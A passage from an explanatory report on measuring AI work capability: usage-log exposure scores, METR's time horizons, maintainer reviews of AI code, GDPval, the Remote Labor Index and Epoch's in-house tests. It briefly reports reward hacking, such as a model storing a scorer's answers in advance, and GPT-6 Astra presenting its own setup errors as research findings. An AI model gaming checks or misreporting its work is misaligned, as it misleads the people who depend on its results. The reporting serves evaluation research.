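If q is 93%, the AI alone has about a 50% chance of completing ten steps successfully. With a person who catches four in five of its errors, the chance falls to 50% only after about 49 steps. The pair can therefore do a task about five times as long, even though the AI is no more capable. The ratio of 19 hours to 3.5 hours is also about five, but this match is weak evidence because nobody has measured how many errors chat users catch. Users can also split up a long task, or notice early that Claude has misunderstood them and explain again.

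The 19-hour figure therefore measures what a person and Claude can do together, not the length of task that Claude can complete alone. The 3.5-hour figure comes closer to measuring what Claude can do alone, but each API record is a single exchange and may be one step of a job that a person is directing.

The 3.5-hour figure also depends on how the line is fitted. API records averaged 1.7 hours of human time and a 49% success rate. A straight line fitted to the individual records would pass through those averages and, because success falls as tasks get longer, would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. The published line is higher, presumably because it gives rare O*NET tasks as much weight as very common ones.

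In both products, people choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of work. Anthropic points out that a better model might not improve the curve, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of the same O*NET tasks. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same fixed set of tasks.

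### How other companies sort conversations

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues, sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request an output such as a draft or a piece of code, and "expressing" messages do neither. These categories imply less than "automation" and "augmentation" do, because a "doing" label means only that the user wanted an output from the AI, not that the AI took over the task. A request for one chart and a request for the whole clinic analysis would both count as "doing".

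*Working with AI* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers of the company's Copilot assistant, separates each conversation into a user goal, the activity the person needs help with, and an AI action, the activity the AI performs. If someone asks how to print a document, the user goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI action is to train a person to use it. This distinction avoids crediting the AI with printing, but it doesn't measure whether the AI's action was good enough to use.

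All three companies match conversations to lists of work activities, and the matching adds errors of its own. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared measures from chat logs with a national survey of workers and found that measures from the logs overcount generic activities. Yin and Ogut cite an example from that research, in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under editing written materials or documents, yet only 1.6% of workers are in occupations whose O*NET profile includes that task.

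The match also doesn't reveal the user's job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* linked US users' work messages to the occupations they had reported. Leaving aside generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of the messages were about work that belongs to another occupation. If a clinic manager asks an AI to analyse appointment records, the request would show up in most logs as data science.

### Observed exposure

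In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the logs with the 2023 exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Their measure, observed exposure, is meant to capture how much of the work a language model could in theory speed up is already being done with Claude in professional settings. A task counts as covered if the ratings mark it as exposed and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentative. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

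If an occupation spends half its time on a task with fully automated use, a quarter on one with augmentative use and a quarter on one that never appears in the logs, it scores 62.5% (0.5 + 0.125). An occupation in which people use Claude for everything, but always collaboratively, scores 50%. The half weight for augmentative use is a judgement call, like the half credit for E2 tasks in the 2023 ratings, and it makes the score a mix of delegation and assistance.

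Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero, such as cooks and lifeguards. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% based on the 2023 ratings, while observed exposure was 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory interpret such gaps as room for use to grow. Some of the gap may instead come from errors in the ratings, or from work that people do with other companies' AI.

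For the June edition, Anthropic linked the usage of about 9,700 Claude users to a survey that asked what share of their work tasks AI could do on its own. Their estimates were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, and people whose own sessions were more automated gave higher estimates. People who hand over whole tasks may have better evidence of what Claude can finish, or they may hand tasks over because they already believed Claude could finish them. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked judgement and context.

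The January report has a related score, "effective AI coverage", which weights tasks by Claude's success rate as well as by time. Radiologists rank high on it because interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports fill much of their day, and Claude's success rate on both is high. This ranking is questionable because many of those chats could come from patients asking about their own scans, and Claude itself judged success by reading the transcripts.

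### The same measure from another platform

Yin and Ogut argue that scores like these depend on whose conversations go into them, though researchers have begun to treat them as fixed facts about occupations, for example to test whether AI has reduced employment. For each occupation, they divide its share of a platform's conversations by its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but 32% of Claude chats and 52% of API use, or about 9 and 15 times their share of employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

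Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure score matters by running the same employment regression ten times on 13.1 million person-year survey records from 2015 to 2024. They changed only the exposure score, using different releases of the Claude data and a score from Microsoft Copilot. All ten estimates linked higher exposure to lower employment after 2022, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower using the earliest Claude chat data and 0.22 points lower using the latest.

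They also rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's composite score, once with chat data and once with API data from the same period. In every release that had both, the chat version gave a negative effect on employment and the API version a positive one, though none of the positive estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, a researcher with only the chat data would have drawn a different conclusion from one with only the API data.

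Yin and Ogut then reweighted the scores by each occupation's employment. The estimated effect shrank by 93% for the composite and by 42% for Copilot, whose conversations more closely match the make-up of the workforce. The most exposed occupations also changed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

They attribute these differences to the platforms' user bases. The logs don't fully support that, because they assign an occupation to the task in a conversation, not to the person who typed it. OpenAI found that over two fifths of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concern an occupation other than the user's, so a platform with mostly programming conversations may not have mostly programmers as users. The reweighting also can't correct for which tasks people within an occupation bring to the AI. The scores still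 aren't fixed properties of occupations, since they vary by platform whatever the reason, but these limits are reasons not to treat the reweighted estimates as the true effect.

Yin and Ogut conclude that logs capture augmentation among people who use AI better than they capture substitution in the workforce. If the clinics stopped employing an analyst, the analyst's chats would disappear from the data. The automated reports that replaced them might appear as API records, but those records would look the same whether or not anyone at the clinics read the reports.

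## Benchmarks that test AI alone against human completion times

On a benchmark, an AI works without help, and its attempts pass or fail by a rule fixed in advance. But a forecaster can't work out from a score of 60% on a set of programming problems how long a task the AI can finish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, makes scores easier to interpret by timing skilled people on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

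Forecasters rely heavily on METR's benchmark. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, all scored by software. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute HCAST task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The last seven, from a benchmark called RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering.

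METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI, and made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successes after two and eight hours give four hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the time themselves.

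Each AI ran inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results. It attempted each task about eight times without human intervention. The researchers turned each score into a pass or a fail. For HCAST, the pass mark was the target that people had also tried to reach. For RE-Bench, it was the average score that people achieved in seven to nine hours. Because some tasks are near-copies of one another, the researchers gave less weight to each task in a larger family of similar tasks.

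The last step is to fit a curve for each AI that relates its success to the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human completion time for the task and p is the predicted chance of success. The fit gives the slope β, which is how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by β.

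A hypothetical AI has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human completion time. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. The AI's 80% horizon is therefore four hours halved 2.3 times, or about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
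|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 95% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The slope of 0.6 in this example is realistic. It makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking the results needs a success rate well above 50%, and at such rates the horizon shrinks to minutes.

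*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which the success rate falls exponentially with task length. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of four hours would come with an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. AIs therefore fail some short tasks and pass some long ones, which flattens the curve.

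METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99% reliability. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, that this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If faulty scoring rejects correct answers on two tasks in a hundred, no AI can reach 99%.

### What the figure does not mean

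A four-hour horizon refers to the time people take to complete a task, not the time the AI spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, METR reports. A long task must also be more than a series of short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

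If the four-hour clinic analysis resembled METR's tasks, an AI with a four-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing it. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. METR's data show that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of the failures are therefore predictable, at least to someone who has already seen the AI attempt the same task, but the horizon alone doesn't identify which tasks the AI will consistently fail.

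It also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is a self-contained assignment with a clear test of success. An analyst at the clinics also has to find out what the managers want to know, which no automatic scorer could grade.

### The series up to mid-2026

In the 2025 paper, horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of 63 failed attempts to see what had improved. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures. o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only 2 of 32, but gave up too early in 16. o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the counts aren't directly comparable. A person watching the AI work could often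 fix either problem with one sentence, but both count as total failures in a test of autonomous completion.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scorer had errors or an AI could too easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the completion times for the rest.

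The first five rows below come from that release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
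| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so its later figures for the first five may differ slightly.

GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the old one, while that of the late-2023 version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend steepened. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. For models since 2024, it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The scaffold also affected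 the estimates, though less consistently. On the old tasks, changing the scaffold and other test software cut o3's estimate from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

METR's estimate of two to three hours for Sonnet 4.5 working alone is close to the 3.5-hour figure from Anthropic's API logs and far below the 19-hour figure from its chats, most of which used the same model. The methods differ too much for the similarity to the API figure to mean much, but the gap with the chat figure is what one would expect if people's contributions accounted for most of the 19 hours.

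### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026, the best models could complete most of the tasks METR had available. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR had few long tasks and the human completion times for those were more often guesses.

The formula shows why the estimates become so imprecise. With a slope of 0.6, an AI with a 16-hour horizon should pass about 65% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 86%. If all 31 of METR's long tasks took exactly eight hours, the two AIs would pass about 20 and 27 of them, respectively. A fourfold difference in horizon would therefore produce a difference of only about seven tasks, most of which METR had never timed. Shorter tasks would distinguish the two AIs even less, since both would nearly always pass them.

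In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Even if a model solved every task, the results would support only a lower bound on its horizon.

### When the AI cheats

With so few failures left, it matters a great deal which attempts count as failures. An AI can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an AI told to make a program 30 times faster might find the inputs that the scorer uses and store the answers in advance. METR searches for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged attempts before it settles the scores.

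METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. With the invented slope of 0.6, these horizons predict success on 57% and 95% of eight-hour tasks, or roughly 18 and 30 out of 31. So a dozen disputed long tasks could account for a 25-fold range.

Neither way of scoring is obviously right. A program that works only on the test inputs is not an acceptable result for someone who delegated the task, so the attempt failed by the definition of autonomous completion. But counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may well have been capable of the honest solution, and a clearer instruction might have produced it. METR could exclude these attempts, but if the model cheats mostly where it is stuck, the remaining tasks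 would be the easier ones and the estimated horizon would be too long. The lower figure is the better guide for someone deciding whether to delegate work. A forecaster worried about what the model could do under other instructions can't dismiss the higher figure, although 270 hours is so far beyond the tasks in the suite that it mainly means "not measurable".

### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human completion times used to estimate it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR used an expert's value for 29% of the 228 tasks because valid timings were missing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating all the human times as uncertain, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. An error in the same direction on every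 task, as large as the typical difference between two people, moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer to finish.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend is fitted to the logarithm of the horizons, so if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the slope doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that an unusually easy or hard task suite shifts all the models' horizons together, so they were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

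The protection fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is. The 2025 paper may contain an example of the opposite. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, whose time labels are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 on their own tasks with 2024 models. They suspect that the labels understate how long an outsider needs, especially for the easier problems, which would make early models look worse and the trend look steeper.

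Nguyen and Fithian ask whether a task that takes a person ten times as long is ten times harder for an AI in any consistent sense. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve shared by 26 AIs, which gave better predictions on tasks held back from the fit. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task in this suite that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three.

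A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Part of the fast growth that METR recorded after GPT-4 occurred in this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters for forecasting because projecting the trend assumes that a doubling will mean the same thing at 100 hours as at one hour, and a doubling has already meant different things at different points on the scale.

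### Tidy tasks and people without context

Critics also object that METR's tasks are too neat. Every task in the 2025 suite has an automatic scorer, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, is most effective on this kind of work. AI companies can train their models on millions of such tasks, so the horizon may grow faster than AI's ability to do work that can't be scored automatically.

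Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources, novelty or surroundings that change while the agent works. AIs did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of equal length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seemed to lower the horizon without slowing its growth. The test was limited because even the messiest tasks had to be ones that software could score, and the researchers did not rule out slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's work. METR later found that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons on real projects.

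METR largely accepts the objection about context. The people it timed were seeing each task for the first time, as the AI was. That makes the comparison fair, but professionals seldom work that way. METR gave a small set of its own software issues to outside contractors and to the people who maintain the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AIs did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

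By those ratios, an AI with a four-hour horizon would succeed half the time at tasks that take a maintainer somewhere between 13 and 48 minutes. METR recommends treating its two-hour tasks as ones that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. For the clinic analysis, that means comparing the horizon with the newcomer's eight hours, although the time saved by delegating depends on how long the clinics' own analyst needs.

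In July 2025, METR applied the method to other kinds of work, outside its own task suite. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude is the difference between six minutes and ten hours. These findings support the argument that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but they also mean that the software figure does not represent the length of task that AI can do in general.

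### The November 2026 update

METR addressed several of these complaints in an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

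*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the models succeed on 50% of week-long tasks, and the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is still about a fifth as long, then they reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about a day.

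A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is half the seven months in the original paper. It falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR had already found in January for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it confirms the faster recent trend but gives no sign of further acceleration. Even so, forecasters had expected shorter horizons. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would pass a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Two more doublings from 40 hours would bring it to about that length around the middle of 2027 at the current rate. However, the task suites differ, and the caveats about estimated times matter more for longer tasks, since few organisations will pay several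 experts to spend weeks on the same problem just to time them.

The update also included tests of judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

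METR's staff were well placed to judge the designs because designing evaluations is a large part of their work, and their standard was close to an employer's. Such a task has no answer key, and an evaluation can run without errors but measure something nobody needs to know. A result of zero is worse if the same staff would have accepted many designs by people, but researchers reject plenty of their colleagues' ideas too.

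The philosophy test usefully compares AI directly with people. It isolates the ability to tell a good argument from a poor one, which an AI would need to check its own work on questions that have no test to run. But the correct scores almost have to come from human judgment, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the judges even when it had good reasons.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of claims about AI, called the more creative evaluations a welcome change and was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. The two tests cover only a small part of what judgment involves, and they don't yield a horizon in hours, but they make it harder to interpret the week-long horizon as a week of a researcher's work. In METR's long tasks, someone has already decided what is worth doing and how to recognise success before the AI starts.

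## Whether professionals would accept the unaided work

On most of METR's time-horizon tasks, a result counts as a success if it passes an automated check. People who have to use the result usually want more. Code has to fit the project it goes into, and a report has to answer the client's question in a form the client can use. When professionals judge the same unaided AI work by such standards, the success rate can fall by half.

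### Code that passes its tests

In *Research Update* (2025), METR's own researchers reviewed AI-written code for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what the task required, but it wasn't easily usable as it stood because it lacked proper tests, broke formatting rules or was badly written. The tasks were large, with human solutions changing over 500 lines of code on average.

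The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covered smaller problems with better methods. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already merged into their code, and accepted only about 68% of them.

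METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged their changes for about 21%. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divides the AI's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human-written changes, which narrows the average gap from 35 percentage points to 24. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment is correct if maintainers reject good changes equally often whoever wrote them and never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the AI's adjusted acceptance rate is too high.

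METR checked whether maintainers were rejecting changes only for lacking finishing touches by counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this lower bar, but the AI scores were still only about half as high as those from the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem, and some solved it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where Sonnet's code failed the tests, Opus's code failed only on quality. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect that improvement, which a programmer who planned to tidy up the code anyway would notice immediately.

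METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the quality problems. But a maintainer who comments is helping the model, so the first-attempt rate is the one that measures autonomous completion. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, which made the review less realistic. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

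Automatic tests can also reject work that is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests are often written to check one particular fix and may reject a different fix that works. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found it in only one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for abandoning the benchmark, which is that it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

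All five models in METR's study are now over a year old. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the company Cognition, also requires code to meet the standards of a working product. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 solved 29.3% of the benchmark's hardest problems, compared with 13.4% for its Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So AI is also improving quickly by the stricter standard, but from a much lower level.

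### Three ways to judge a finished product

Most office work has no automatic tests, so researchers have people judge the AI's work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, compare it with a professional's. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech had workers evaluate AI output on many more tasks.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* |
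|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | A task from their occupation, with any files and their own finished work | A real freelance brief, the client's files and the work a freelancer delivered | Text-based tasks derived from O*NET |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which version is the AI's | Human evaluators who take the client's point of view | Experienced workers |
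| What counts as success | The AI's version is better than the professional's, or as good | A reasonable client would accept the AI's version, judged against the freelancer's | The worker finds the output good enough |

GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine industries. When OpenAI introduced it in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. Scores on the 220 public tasks have since risen to around 85%. Mercor's *OTS held-out GDPval leaderboard* compares such scores with results on other tasks that Mercor has withheld. Mercor sells expert-made tasks to AI developers.

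| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the held-out tasks. The held-out tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't obviously reverse the order. Some of the public scores probably come from training on the public tasks or on close imitations. Mercor may also judge the work differently from OpenAI, so the rise from under half to 86% is a poor measure of progress.

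Another version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, turns blind comparisons between pairs of outputs into chess-style ratings. These ratings rank the models but include no threshold for acceptable work.

The Remote Labor Index has a much harder mix of work, including 3D models, architectural plans, animation and audio as well as data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about $600 each on average. Half of the projects took longer than 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

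When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved that score on only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, which matches 38 successes in 240 projects. It also reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

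Part of the rise came from a better set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to use, and $50 for the others. No person helped, so the work still counts as unaided.

At launch, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to work like the clinic analysis, which is much more like report writing and data retrieval than animation.

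Some of the newer failures are hard to see. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did, around 3%. But the judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center attributes the leniency to the fact that the judge must open the files in professional software and operate it well, which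 is also difficult for the AI workers. The judge's leniency is a reason to distrust any high score on office work that rests on an AI judge alone.

The evaluators' verdicts also show that AI succeeds about as often on projects that took the freelancer a long time as on short ones. This doesn't fit the assumption behind time horizons, which is that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Current models can't transcribe music, though a skilled person does it quickly, and they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A single time horizon in hours would therefore describe AI's performance on these projects badly.

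Mertens and colleagues have the broadest sample, with over 60,000 evaluations of more than 6,000 tasks. They tested whether AI improves in "crashing waves", jumping from poor to good on a narrow set of tasks at a time, or in "rising tides", improving gradually on many tasks at once. They found little evidence of crashing waves. If they are right, workers would see AI get somewhat more reliable at most parts of their job each year, and would have some warning before it could do any one part alone. However, their sample includes only tasks that can be done in text, which excludes much of the work that AI fails at in the Remote Labor Index.

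### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general AI ability.

The project grew out of a trial in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed that people regularly try AI on their actual work tasks, and he began with his own. The AI failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

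Epoch published a larger round in October, with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It then had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

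Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would be comfortable automating a task only if a model met all the requirements, and it would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

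The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and had more trouble with judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart.

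A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. The requirements that models meet may be the easier ones, as Hong and colleagues point out, and a single unmet requirement can make the whole result useless. A model can earn a lot of partial credit while fully completing very few tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the best results of any model but fully solved only 3%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable output. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would find only by combining several sources, so their mistakes take longer to catch.

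Epoch's test has an unusually realistic standard, because the organisation knows what it would accept from its own staff. But the test is small, and one research group's work may not resemble work elsewhere. The choice of tasks also lowers the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, models will always fail most of the remaining tasks, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over.

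### From a good deliverable to one that nobody checks

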